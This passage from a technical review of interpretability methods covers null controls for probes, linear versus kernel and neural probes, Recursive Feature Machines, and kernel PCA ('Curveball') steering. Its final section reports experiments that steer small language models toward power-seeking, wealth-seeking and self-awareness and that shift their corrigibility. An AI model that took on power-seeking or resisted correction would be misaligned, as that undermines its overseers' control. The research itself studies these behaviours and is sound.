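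Raval and colleagues' measurement of curvature in real activations also needs a null control. They trained variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress each activation to a few coordinates and then reconstruct it. For pairs of activations, they divided the length of the shortest path, measured in activation space, by the straight-line distance between the compressed coordinates. They interpret ratios well above 1 as evidence against a flat geometry, but a difference in scale can also produce such ratios. If the activations filled a flat plane with a standard deviation of 5 in every direction, training would push the compressed coordinates towards a standard deviation of 1. Reconstruction would then stretch all distances about fivefold, giving a ratio of about 5. Running the measure on flat simulated data with the same variances as the activations would show how much of the reported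 distortion is due to scale.

### A class difference of zero

Hai and Li also tested their measure of class separation on data with no difference between the classes. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance s, the gap between the class averages after correcting for the spread within each class:

s² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the difference between the averages and Σ is the covariance within a class. With 768 dimensions, 300 points and a true s of zero, the naive estimate was 3.24. Taken at face value, that would mean an AUC of 0.99 for data on which no classifier can do better than 0.5.

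The formula in the previous section for the distance between two random groups predicts √(4 × 768/300), or 3.2, so chance accounts for nearly all of the estimate. The naive method squares the random error in Δ, and because squares are never negative, the errors add up over the 768 dimensions. Cross-fitting estimates Δ separately on two halves of the data and multiplies one estimate by the other. The errors in the two halves are independent, so their products tend to cancel. This reduced s² from 10.5 to 0.25 and the estimate s to 0.50, which makes the remainder look larger because s is a square root. In the feature space of a kernel, the same inflation comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where each point is compared with itself.

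Cross-validation also removes the inflation from a probe's score, but the score can still differ from 0.5 by chance. For a fixed rule and 150 held-out points in each class, the standard deviation of the AUC is 0.033 when the labels are unrelated to the activations. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level therefore requires an AUC above 0.555. Hai and Li checked this by running their whole procedure, five-fold cross-validation with five different random splits, on pure noise.

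| How the test treats the five splits | AUC needed with 300 points | False positives (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| As five independent samples | 0.525 | 22–37% |
| As one sample | 0.555 | 7–11% |
| As one sample, with the margin widened by 1.4 | 0.577 | 2–4% |

The first test fails badly because splitting the same 300 points again adds almost no information. The second is still too lenient because the folds share training data. Even the third gave 12 per cent false positives when some points were deliberately repeated, so prompt sets with many near-duplicates may have the same problem. The factor of 1.4 comes from linear probes with one fixed penalty. A kernel probe may need a different factor, which a researcher can find by running the same check on noise.

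### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels keeps the real activations, including the clusters and repeated wording that pure noise lacks, and breaks only their link with the concept. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang developed this idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They were concerned that a flexible probe may score well by memorising its training data and not because of anything the model represents. In a control task, each word receives a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as the score on the real task minus the score on the control task.

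*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used this control in a study of function vectors. A function vector is the difference in mean activations between prompts that contain worked examples of a task and prompts that don't. Steering with it can make the model perform the task, such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models. In 10 of the 72 task-model pairs, steering worked even though applying the model's own output layer to its intermediate activations did not recover the answer. The answer might still have been there in a nonlinear form, so Nadaf trained a two-layer neural decoder to look for it. Nadaf held out a fifth of the inputs and counted a prediction as correct if the answer was among the decoder's ten highest-scoring tokens.

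When the task was to name an object's colour, the decoder scored between 0.82 and 0.88 across the six models, and between 0.88 and 0.99 with shuffled labels. A few colours cover most objects, so a decoder that ignores the activation and always lists ten common colours gets a near-perfect score. Without the shuffled-label control, Nadaf would have concluded that all six models represent object colour in a form the decoder can read.

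The decoder passed the shuffled-label test on other tasks. When identifying the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.91 on real labels and 0.35 on shuffled ones, close to what listing ten of the 26 letters would give. Overall, Nadaf counts five of the ten puzzling combinations as cases where the decoder found the answer.

The five results are not equally strong. Nadaf required a selectivity of at least 0.05, but each task has only 60 to 95 inputs, so the held-out fifth contains 12 to 19, and a single input shifts the score by more than 0.05. For capitals in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the decoder scored 0.12 with a selectivity of 0.11, or about two countries out of 18. That was also the highest result across 16 layers, so chance is a plausible explanation. The result for first letters in Gemma is much harder to attribute to chance because it rests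 on a gap of roughly ten words out of 17.

The split determines what a shuffled-label control can detect. Nadaf's decoder was not trained on the held-out inputs, so memorising labels could not help it, and the control mainly measured how much the decoder could gain from label frequencies. Label frequencies give no such gain in a contrastive set with equal groups, so the AUC on shuffled labels should be close to 0.5. A clearly higher AUC suggests leakage between training and test data, provided that near-duplicate prompts keep the same shuffled label.

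Hai and Li ran a similar control on language-model activations. They gave random labels to sentences without demographic markers and trained linear, RBF and neural probes on them. None of the 72 tests found a signal, and every AUC was within 0.069 of 0.5. Properly separated test data therefore prevented false positives even with flexible probes. This result depended on the random labels, because when they labeled some of the same sentences by the gender stereotype of the occupation mentioned, a linear probe reached an AUC of 1.0.

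Shuffled labels can't expose a confound, because shuffling breaks both the labels' link to the behaviour and their link to the answer letter. A quadratic probe that relies on the product of letter and layout would therefore have high selectivity. The control supports the claim that activations contain information about the labels, but it doesn't show what that information is or whether the model uses it.

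### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it provides a different null control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

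The AI version used BERT, a language model from 2018, with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens. They tested whether each principal component in each layer correlated with the sentiment of the review. Some correlations passed the 5 per cent threshold, as expected by chance. With 20 components in each of 12 layers, for example, about 12 of the 240 tests should pass even if no component is related to sentiment. The researchers deliberately left out the usual correction for multiple tests, which they expect would remove these results.

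A simple probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance under cross-validation, and correcting for multiple tests does not remove this result. The probe probably succeeds because the activations do contain information about sentiment. A random network scrambles its input but does not erase it, so the average activation still depends on which words the sentence contains, and words such as "wonderful" and "terrible" allow a probe to predict the sentiment. As with the simulated random networks described earlier, the probe's score is valid, but it does not show that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

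The paper proposes comparing the trained model's score with the scores of random networks instead of with chance. A researcher runs the complete analysis on the trained model and on B copies of its architecture with fresh random weights. If k copies score at least as high as the trained model, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just below 0.05. When the paper applied this test to probing, some false discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller. If a trained model passes, the concept is easier to read from it than from random networks, but the difference could still come from a confound that training made easier to read.

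With kernel methods, the same bandwidth and λ can give very different effective degrees of freedom on random and trained networks, because their eigenvalues can differ greatly. The trained network might then score higher only because the settings suit it better. Choosing the bandwidth and λ separately for each random network avoids this.

*The Dead Salmons* also suggests a null control that takes less compute, a random rotation of the activations at the layer under study. This control is useless for most kernel probes, because a rotation preserves all distances and inner products. The Gram matrix of an RBF or polynomial kernel therefore stays the same, and so does the probe's score. Rotation can still be informative for steering, because the model's later layers have not been rotated to match.

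### Maps that fit an algorithm to almost any network

Probing only reads a model's activations. One response to its problems is to change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that flexible methods can produce convincing false results in these tests too. The paper studied causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

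One of their tasks uses sentences that introduce two people and end just before naming the one who receives something from the other, so the model has to supply the name. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The test passes the middle-layer activations for each of two sentences through an invertible function, the alignment map. It then copies some of the resulting coordinates from one sentence to the other, reverses the map and lets the model finish. If those coordinates hold the variable, the model should give the same answer as the algorithm does when its variable is swapped. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of held-out cases in which this happens.

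Researchers train the alignment map to make this accuracy as high as possible. Earlier work used linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the activations. Sutter and colleagues also tried invertible neural networks. They tested the maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and, for a second task, on a small three-layer network. In that task, the network receives two pairs of vectors and must decide whether the vectors match in both pairs or in neither.

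| Network | Can it do the task? | Accuracy with a nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained | yes | near perfect at every layer |
| Small network, random weights | no | over 80% |
| Pythia 410M, trained | yes | near perfect |
| Pythia 31M and 70M, trained | no | high, but below the random versions |
| Pythia, all sizes, random weights | no | near perfect |

An algorithm cannot explain how a network performs a task that the network cannot perform, so the alignment map must be solving the task. A random network keeps information about the sentence, and a flexible map can compute the right answer from that information and then set an activation that makes the network output it. Testing on held-out data does not reveal the problem, because the map's solution also works on new sentences.

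Sutter and colleagues also prove that a perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, assuming mainly that every layer preserves all information about the input and can produce every output. They describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting, since constructing it takes perfect knowledge of the network. The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. In practice, no kind of map fit one algorithm proposed for the small network, which copied the first vector and did the rest in a single step. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map.

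A random network is the control for interpreting an alignment result. The largest Pythia model began to learn the naming task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map reached near-perfect accuracy before, at and after that point, so its accuracy is no evidence of what the model learned. A linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. The linear map's accuracy is much better evidence, although a linear map would miss a variable that the model stores nonlinearly.

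Kernel PCA steering is less prone to this problem because it builds its map from the activations without training on the model's answers. But a researcher who tries many kernels, degrees and bandwidths and keeps whichever steers best is using the model's answers to choose the map. Repeating the search with shuffled labels would show how much steering the choice of settings can produce by itself.

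## Linear, kernel and neural probes compared on the same prompts

Researchers choose whether the right answer is linear in a simulation, but nobody knows whether it is linear for real activations. Researchers can still fit linear, kernel and neural probes to the same prompts and compare their scores. Hai and Li did this on six language models with 300 examples per fit, close to the size of a typical contrastive prompt set.

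### Purity, and why fully marked pairs can't rank methods

The six models were four sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters), BERT, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes had to detect gender, race, religion and age. For each attribute, Hai and Li wrote 340 contrastive pairs, such as "The man works as a carpenter" and "The woman works as a carpenter", plus 680 neutral sentences in the same contexts with "person" or "individual" in place of the attribute marker. The input to the probes was the middle layer's activations, averaged over all tokens in the sentence. Cross-validation kept all sentences from the same context in one fold.

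Purity, written α, is the share of sentences that carry a marker. The rest are neutral and get random labels, because they contain no evidence about the attribute. At a purity of 0.3, a set of 300 sentences has 90 marked sentences with correct labels and 210 neutral ones labeled by coin toss.

Purity limits the AUC that any probe can reach. Suppose the two marked groups form normal clouds of the same shape at Mahalanobis distance s, and the neutral sentences form another such cloud halfway between them. In a random pair of one positive and one negative example, both are marked with probability α², exactly one is marked with probability 2α(1 − α), and neither is marked with probability (1 − α)². The best possible AUC is therefore

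α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/2√2) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The formula given earlier for perfectly separated markers is the limit for large s.

When every sentence carries a marker, the AUC reduces to Φ(s/√2), which exceeds 0.997 at s = 4. The measured values of s ranged from 8.3, for gender in Qwen, to 39.8, for age in the largest GPT-2, and all 24 combinations of model and attribute gave a linear AUC of 1.000. No kernel can improve on that score, so a fully marked set can show that a kernel is worse than a linear probe, but not better. The simple sentence templates do not fully explain the perfect scores, because when Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase the pairs, the AUC stayed between 0.984 and 1.000 even though s fell by about half.

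The probes' scores can differ more at lower purity. The limit is 0.755 at a purity of 0.3 and 0.595 at 0.1. With 300 sentences and a purity of 0.3, the linear probes scored between 0.67 and 0.73. The formula predicted the scores at nine levels of purity from one measurement of s, with a typical error of 0.015 and at most 0.048 for any combination. It therefore describes these activations well, even though real activations are not exactly normally distributed.

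Hai and Li prove that under these assumptions the limit also applies to nonlinear probes. The odds that a sentence belongs to the positive group rise steadily along one direction, so the best ranking of sentences is linear. A kernel probe could beat the linear probe only if it came closer to the limit or if the assumptions failed. The comparison therefore mainly measures how much flexibility hurts a probe's performance when it can do little to help.

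### What flexibility cost on 300 sentences

Hai and Li compared the same kinds of linear, RBF and neural probes they had used in their simulations. They tested the probes at purities of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, for a total of 72 settings.

| Probe | Median change in AUC against linear | Settings with a gain above 0.005 | Detections in 72 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | – | – | 69 |
| RBF machine | −0.068 | 0 | 46 |
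| Neural | −0.015 | 4 | 53 |

A detection is an AUC above 0.577, the strictest of the thresholds tested on noise earlier. At a purity of 0.1, the best possible AUC is 0.018 above this threshold, so a small loss in AUC can turn a detection into a miss. The detection counts therefore make the neural probe look worse than its median loss of 0.015 suggests. The 72 settings reuse the same sentence contexts, and two thirds come from the GPT-2 family, so they provide much less evidence than 72 independent experiments would.

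The neural probe's loss is small even though the probe has many more weights than training examples. For GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries, it has about 49,000 weights, and each fold trains it on 240 sentences. Hai and Li used early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every label, and this probably limited overfitting.

All four of its gains came at a purity of 0.3, and the largest was 0.035, for religion. Three of the four were on BERT, where the linear probes fell furthest below the theoretical limit. This could be due to a curved boundary or to better regularization, as early stopping may have suited BERT's activations better than the linear probe's fixed penalty. With 72 comparisons, a few gains of this size could also arise by chance.

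### How much of the kernel's loss is poor tuning

Hai and Li did not tune the RBF support vector machine. They set C, which limits how much weight a single training point can have, to 1 and used a default rule for the bandwidth. They also rescaled every entry of the activations to variance 1, and for such data the rule gives the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/d), where d is the number of entries.

If the entries were independent, the typical squared distance would be 2d and the typical similarity exp(−2), or 0.14, which corresponds to a bandwidth of half the median distance. In El Karoui's approximation, each diagonal value of 1 in the Gram matrix is then the sum of about 0.14 from the constant, 0.27 from the linear part and 0.59 from the identity term, which acts as a hidden penalty. This penalty is more than twice the linear part, whereas it was less than a third of the linear part with the median-distance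 bandwidth.

Under such a strong penalty, nearly every training point would reach the maximum weight that C = 1 allows. A classifier that weights all training points equally is close to difference-in-means, and it cannot correct for how activations spread within each group. The RBF machine may therefore have done worse because it underfitted, not because it overfitted. Real activations have correlated entries, so the calculation is only a guide. Still, the median loss of 0.068 is for an untuned RBF machine, and a search over C and bandwidth inside the training folds might have reduced it. Hai and Li did not tune the linear probe either, but a default can suit one method better than another.

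They did test stronger regularization on the linear probe. Here too, C sets the weight of training errors relative to the penalty, so a smaller C means stronger regularization. With C = 1 and a purity of 0.3, the training AUC stayed near 1 at every sample size even though 70 per cent of the labels were random, so the linear probe was also memorising. Judging from the test scores above, its training AUC was about 0.3 higher than its test AUC with 300 sentences.

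More data could reduce this gap only slightly. No probe can score above 0.755 on new sentences at this purity, so the gap cannot fall below 0.245 while the training AUC remains at 1. In the 12 combinations that Hai and Li tested, the gap shrank as n^−0.06 to n^−0.12, so ten times as many sentences would reduce it by only 13 to 24 per cent. With C = 0.01, it shrank as n^−0.29 to n^−0.37, so the same increase would reduce it by about half. The stronger penalty apparently stopped the probe from fitting every random label. But Hai and Li report only how fast the gap shrank, and the gap can shrink because the training score falls, without any improvement on new sentences.

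The activations had an intrinsic dimension of only 4.3 to 6.9, estimated from the distances between each point and its 10 to 20 nearest neighbours. Three hundred prompts are enough to fit a general cubic rule in about seven dimensions, by the rough thresholds given earlier. If intrinsic dimension determined how much data a probe needs, the RBF machine should have had enough to at least match the linear probe.

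Several things besides the bandwidth could explain why it didn't. The estimator underestimates dimension, by up to 40 per cent on simulated flat data with 25 dimensions. Sentences built from a few templates also vary in few ways, so the low dimension may partly reflect the prompts rather than the model. Most importantly, a low intrinsic dimension doesn't limit overfitting by itself, as shown in the theory above, and here even the linear probe fitted random labels.

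### Recursive Feature Machines

The best-developed case for nonlinear probes comes from Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*. They use Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs), which fit a kernel method repeatedly and learn along the way which directions matter. The kernel is a Laplace kernel, which resembles the RBF kernel but depends on distance instead of squared distance:

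k(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

Here L is the bandwidth and M is a matrix that sets how much each direction counts towards the distance. The procedure for one layer has four steps.

1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that all directions count equally, and fit the labels by kernel ridge regression.
2. At each training activation, compute the gradient of the fitted function f. The gradient is the direction in which f rises fastest.
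3. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose and average the results, M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ. This matrix is the average gradient outer product.
4. Refit the kernel with the new M, repeat for a few rounds, and take the leading eigenvectors of the final M as the concept's directions.

If f is linear, f(x) = w·x, its gradient is w everywhere and M is wwᵀ, so the leading eigenvector is the linear probe's direction. For the disc inside a ring, the rule f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 4 has the gradient (2x₁, 2x₂). Averaging the gradient's outer product over both classes gives an M with eigenvalue 9.5 for each direction in the plane and zero for every other direction. The method therefore finds the plane that difference-in-means misses, but a detector still needs both coordinates and a curved rule.

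The new M also makes the kernel ignore directions that f doesn't use. This addresses the main difficulty in the theory above, that a kernel in thousands of dimensions spreads its fit over millions of irrelevant features. But M comes from the same labels as the fit. With few prompts, the first fit may depend on chance directions, and the next round then gives those directions more weight.

For detection, Beaglehole and colleagues either use the RFM from the best single layer or project the activations at every layer onto that layer's directions and train a second predictor on all the projections. They compared RFMs with linear methods on sets of text containing hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as true. The table gives percentage accuracy for the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

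| Test | RFM | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 91.6 ± 0.5 | 92.0 ± 0.2 | 92.8 ± 0.2 |
| HaluEval, general responses | 82.0 ± 0.3 | 78.6 ± 0.2 | 71.0 ± 0.5 |
| FAVA | 63.9 ± 3.1 | 62.6 ± 4.6 | 57.8 ± 4.2 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2 ± 5.3 | 68.6 ± 5.7 | 67.9 ± 4.9 |

The RFM's clearest win over linear regression is on general responses, a transfer test that reuses directions learned from question answering. It leads there by 3.4 points, far more than the spread between random splits. Most of that lead disappeared when Beaglehole and colleagues used linear regression to combine layers, which gave 84.6 per cent with RFM directions and 84.0 per cent with linear ones. On question answering, with about 12,000 training examples, both linear methods beat the RFM on single layers.

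HaluEval-Wild is closest in size to a contrastive prompt set, with 550 training and 50 test items. Its task is to sort questions that tend to provoke hallucinations into six categories. The RFM beats logistic regression by 2.3 points, slightly more than the 2 points that one test item is worth. An accuracy of 70 per cent on 50 items has a standard error of 6.5 points from sampling alone. The lead could still be real, because methods tested on the same splits share much of their error. Checking whether the RFM wins consistently would require the difference on each split, not just the two averages.

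Results on harmful and toxic text were also mixed. The measure was the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests to AI agents, the single-layer RFM scored 0.850 with Llama-3.3-70B, against 0.731 for logistic and 0.669 for linear regression. On ToxicChat, a set of toxic user messages, single-layer linear regression beat the RFM on all three models, by 0.045 to 0.082. On TruthGen, which pairs true and false statements, the RFM and linear regression were within 0.01 of each other on every model.

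An RFM's success would not show that the concept is curved. Beaglehole and colleagues interpret their results as support for the view that models represent many concepts as directions or small flat subspaces. If they are right, the kernel helps by estimating the direction more accurately.

Researchers already use RFMs with very few prompts. Beaglehole and colleagues report using as few as 64 per concept, and Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, extract steering directions from 50 to 200. At this scale, other choices can matter more than the kernel. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, used RFMs to find steering directions for 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B and varied only which of the prompt's last four tokens supplied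 the activations. Depending on the token, the share of fears that steered successfully ranged from about 9 to 75 per cent, and the token that worked best for fears worked worst for moods. They saw similar swings with linear methods, so comparing a kernel method with a linear one means little if the two use activations from different tokens.

### Predicting whether a model will succeed

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's activations, taken before it writes anything, to predict whether it will solve a problem. They searched over eight penalty strengths for the linear probe and five for a neural probe with 256 hidden units. They chose the penalty, layer and token position on validation data and used the test data once. This comparison is therefore fairer on tuning than the one by Hai and Li.

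The neural probe's strongest result came from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. The probes predicted whether the most common of the model's five answers to a mathematics problem would be correct. At high effort, the neural probe reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning leaves the information in the activations but makes it harder for a linear probe to extract.

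| Model and target | Training problems | Linear | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort, mathematics | 598 to 6,000 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort, mathematics | 598 to 6,000 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort, mathematics | 598 to 6,000 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort, success rate on school competition problems | 640 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 458 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
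| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, programming | 458 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The scores are AUCs, except in the row for competition problems, which gives a rank correlation. A rank correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect ranking.

The evidence for a gain at high effort is weaker than it looks. Each mathematics score is an average over three datasets, and one of them, AIME-2025, has only 30 test problems. At high effort the model solves 93.3 per cent of these and fails two, so the AUC on this dataset depends on where the probe ranks those two problems. Moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes that AUC by 0.5. If the three datasets count equally, the average changes by 0.17, which is more than the 0.12 gap between the probes.

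The other results don't support a general shift to a nonlinear code either. With the same model, the neural probe was slightly worse than the linear one at medium effort and much worse on the competition problems at high effort. Across all 15 AUC comparisons, it scored higher than the linear probe in three, the same in one and lower in 11. Its drop to 0.56 on the smaller coding model is probably due to a failed training run, since the larger model in the same family showed almost no difference between the probes. Such failures are a practical drawback of neural probes on small sets. Kernel ridge regression avoids this problem because it has an exact solution and no random starting point.

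The results are partly consistent with an effect of sample size. When trained on a few hundred problems, the neural probe did worse in all six programming comparisons and in four of the five comparisons where the probes predicted success rates on competition problems. It had the higher AUC only on mathematics datasets, two of which have thousands of training problems. But the tasks differ in much more than size, so training both probes on random subsets of one large dataset would be a better test.

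### Medical answers and a gain that a straight line can match

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* uses contrastive prompts built from 500 medical exam questions. Each question appears once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one, and the researchers asked the model whether the answer was medically correct. They trained probes on 400 questions in textbook style and tested them on the other 100 in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. They kept both versions of each question together in either the training set or the test set.

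Across four models and four styles, a neural probe with 128 hidden units scored on average 0.037 higher in AUC than logistic regression. The two probes' 95 per cent intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 conditions, and the researchers concluded that the neural probe adds no meaningful signal. That conclusion is a little too strong, because overlapping intervals don't show that two probes are equal. Both probes were tested on the same questions, so an interval for the difference would be narrower than the separate intervals suggest.

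The choice of layer also favoured the linear probe. The researchers picked the layer where logistic regression did best on the held-out textbook questions and trained the neural probe at that same layer. This inflates the linear score slightly, and the neural probe might have done better at another layer, so its true gain could be larger than 0.037.

But the gain need not come from curvature. On clinical notes, the style furthest from the training data, difference-in-means beat logistic regression by 0.070 on average, though it is linear and has no penalty to tune. The logistic probe, with its penalty fixed at C = 1, had evidently fitted details of the textbook style that did not carry over. A neural probe with early stopping could also gain by fitting fewer of these details, without using any nonlinear structure. Before attributing a gain of this size to curvature, a researcher should try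 difference-in-means and a linear probe with a tuned penalty.

### Kernel choice and degree with more data

An older result on syntax favours kernels. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe (2019) learns a linear map under which the distances between the words of a sentence match their distances in its grammatical tree. In *A Non-linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) replaced the probe's inner products with kernel values without changing the number of parameters. With regularization, the RBF kernel gave a statistically significant improvement in all six languages they tested, and they concluded that models encode part of their syntactic knowledge nonlinearly.

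Giving both methods the same number of parameters makes the comparison fairer, although they can still differ in flexibility. The probe, which predicts the distance between each pair of words in a sentence, also receives far more information per example than a contrastive probe does. A 20-word sentence provides 190 distances, while a contrastive prompt provides one label. The distances are not independent, but a few hundred sentences still constrain a kernel much more tightly than a few hundred yes-or-no labels do.

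In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) extend a linear probe with polynomial terms of higher degree. They train the terms progressively, so a user can stop after the linear term for a check that takes little compute, or add more terms for harder cases. This shows what each degree adds, unlike separate fits at degrees 1, 2 and 3. These truncated polynomial classifiers matched or beat neural probes of the same size at detecting harmful text. But they were tested on WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, which contain tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands of labeled examples respectively. A quadratic term that helps at that scale may only add noise with 300 prompts.

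### What separates the gains from the losses

A nonlinear probe can help only if the linear score leaves room for improvement. There was no room on fully marked pairs, where the linear AUC was already 1, and very little where neutral sentences set the limit. Hai and Li recommend trying a nonlinear probe only when the linear probe falls measurably short of the limit that purity allows. This is a sensible first check, but the medical results suggest that a badly chosen penalty can also cause a shortfall.

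Label quality probably explains part of the difference between the medical study and the one by Hai and Li, since both tested small neural probes on a few hundred items. The medical probes learned from 800 statements whose labels nearly all carried information, and the neural probe gained slightly. In Hai and Li's study, seven labels in ten were random at a purity of 0.3, and any flexibility used to fit those labels was wasted. Contrastive sets that researchers label by hand are usually closer to the medical case, while sets labeled by whether a model refused or made a mistake can be much noisier.

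Restricting where a probe can be flexible also seems to help. An RFM concentrates on a few directions, and a truncated polynomial starts from a linear probe. A standard RBF kernel treats all directions alike and does not start from a linear probe. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no study here compared restricted and unrestricted kernels on the same few hundred prompts with equal tuning.

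The RFM's large lead on AgentHarm, 0.12 over the better linear method, is the hardest result to explain without nonlinear structure. But on Gemma-2-9B, the single-layer RFM and logistic regression tied at 0.736. When Beaglehole and colleagues combined the layers of the larger Llama model, purely linear regression rose from 0.669 to 0.825, compared with 0.847 using RFM directions. A linear method that used all the layers therefore achieved most of the gain that the kernel seemed to provide at one layer.

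## Kernel methods used to change model behaviour or remove a concept

Steering is harder than probing because it has to produce a new activation that the rest of the model can use, whereas a probe only scores an existing one. An error in the fitted curve can therefore change what the model writes. Removing a concept is harder still, because another classifier may recover the concept from any trace that the fit misses.

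### A step through kernel PCA space

Raval and colleagues call their method Curveball steering. For one layer, it works as follows.

1. Record the activations of the contrastive examples, subtract their average, and compute the Gram matrix with the polynomial kernel (x·y + γ)^p.
2. Centre the Gram matrix and keep its 20 leading eigenvectors. These give any activation a list of 20 coordinates, z(a).
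3. Average the coordinates of each class and scale the difference between the averages to length 1. Call the result u.
4. For each token the model generates, take the activation a at the last position and move its coordinates to z(a) + αu, where α is the steering strength.
5. Convert the new coordinates back into an activation with an approximate inverse, g.
6. Add the residual a − g(z(a)), the part of the original activation that g fails to reproduce.

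The steered activation is therefore

a + g(z(a) + αu) − g(z(a))

The conversion in step 5 is known as the pre-image problem, and it often has no exact solution. For example, the features of the kernel (x·y + 1)² described earlier include √2x₂ and x₂², which are both 0 for the point (1, 0). Suppose a step adds 3 to x₂² and leaves every other feature the same. No point has the resulting features, because x₂ would have to be ±√3 to match the new value of x₂² and 0 to match √2x₂. The points (0.5, 1.32) and (0.5, −1.32) are equally close and closer than any others. Their average, (0.5, 0), is a worse match than the starting point.

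For language models, Raval and colleagues describe an inverse based on kernel ridge regression, but add that a weighted average of training points was more stable. They used scikit-learn's kernel PCA, whose inverse is a second kernel regression that predicts the whole activation from its coordinates. A cubic function of 20 coordinates has 1,771 coefficients, and each of the 2,048 entries in a Llama-3.2-1B activation requires its own function. Regularization makes such a fit possible with fewer examples, but the mapping back to activation space can still easily overfit.

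If the kernel has degree 1 and the inverse is linear, z(a) cancels and the formula adds the same vector to every activation. This vector is the difference-in-means projected onto the 20 leading principal components. The paper's linear baseline is the full difference-in-means, so Curveball could outperform it by discarding the other components, even if the nonlinearity contributes nothing.

The residual preserves details of the prompt that the 20 coordinates lose, but its direction stays fixed as steering moves the reconstructed point along the curve. Suppose the training data lie on a circle of radius 1 and a new activation lies just outside it, at (1.2, 0), so its residual is (0.2, 0). Steering halfway round the circle moves the reconstructed point to (−1, 0), and adding the residual gives (−0.8, 0), which is inside the circle. The residual also hides poor reconstruction at α = 0, because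 the formula then returns a exactly, however bad g is. Errors such as the variance inflation described earlier appear only once steering starts.

### Data and the choice of kernel

To fit Curveball, Raval and colleagues had a language model write new examples for four behaviours and four traits, rather than using a typical contrastive prompt set. This gave between 5,682 and 9,778 training items per concept. They drew 1,500 to 2,000 activations from each set for the kernel fit. They list the need for large and diverse activation sets as a limitation of the method.

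The number of independent examples is smaller than these totals. The 8,268 items for power-seeking come from 2,067 questions, an average of four items per question. The questions cover 144 subtopics, and one prompt template produced them all. Length is also a likely confound in the trait sets. In the sample conversations, the neutral answer is one or two short sentences, while the humorous, excited or sad answer is usually a full paragraph, so a vector or curve fitted to these activations could partly represent length.

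Raval and colleagues searched over 71 kernel settings for each combination of model, concept and layer. The settings covered linear, RBF and polynomial kernels, degrees 1 to 3, seven kernel coefficients and three constants. They chose the setting that best reconstructed the activations, using a held-out quarter of the data as well as the training data.

Because this criterion does not use the model's answers, the kernel search could not directly inflate the steering results. But low reconstruction error doesn't show that a kernel has captured the behaviour. Most of the variation in the activations may come from topic and wording, and a kernel that reproduces that variation well can still miss the difference between the classes. Degrees 2 and 3 reconstructed the activations about equally well in most cases, so the criterion gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

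### Mixed steering results

Raval and colleagues tested Curveball on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For the behaviours, they measured the increase in the probability of the matching answer to a multiple-choice question. For the traits, another language model scored free-text answers from 0 to 100. The table gives the gains over the unsteered model.

| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
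|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking (%) | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking (%) | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness (%) | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility (%) | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement (score) | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour (score) | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
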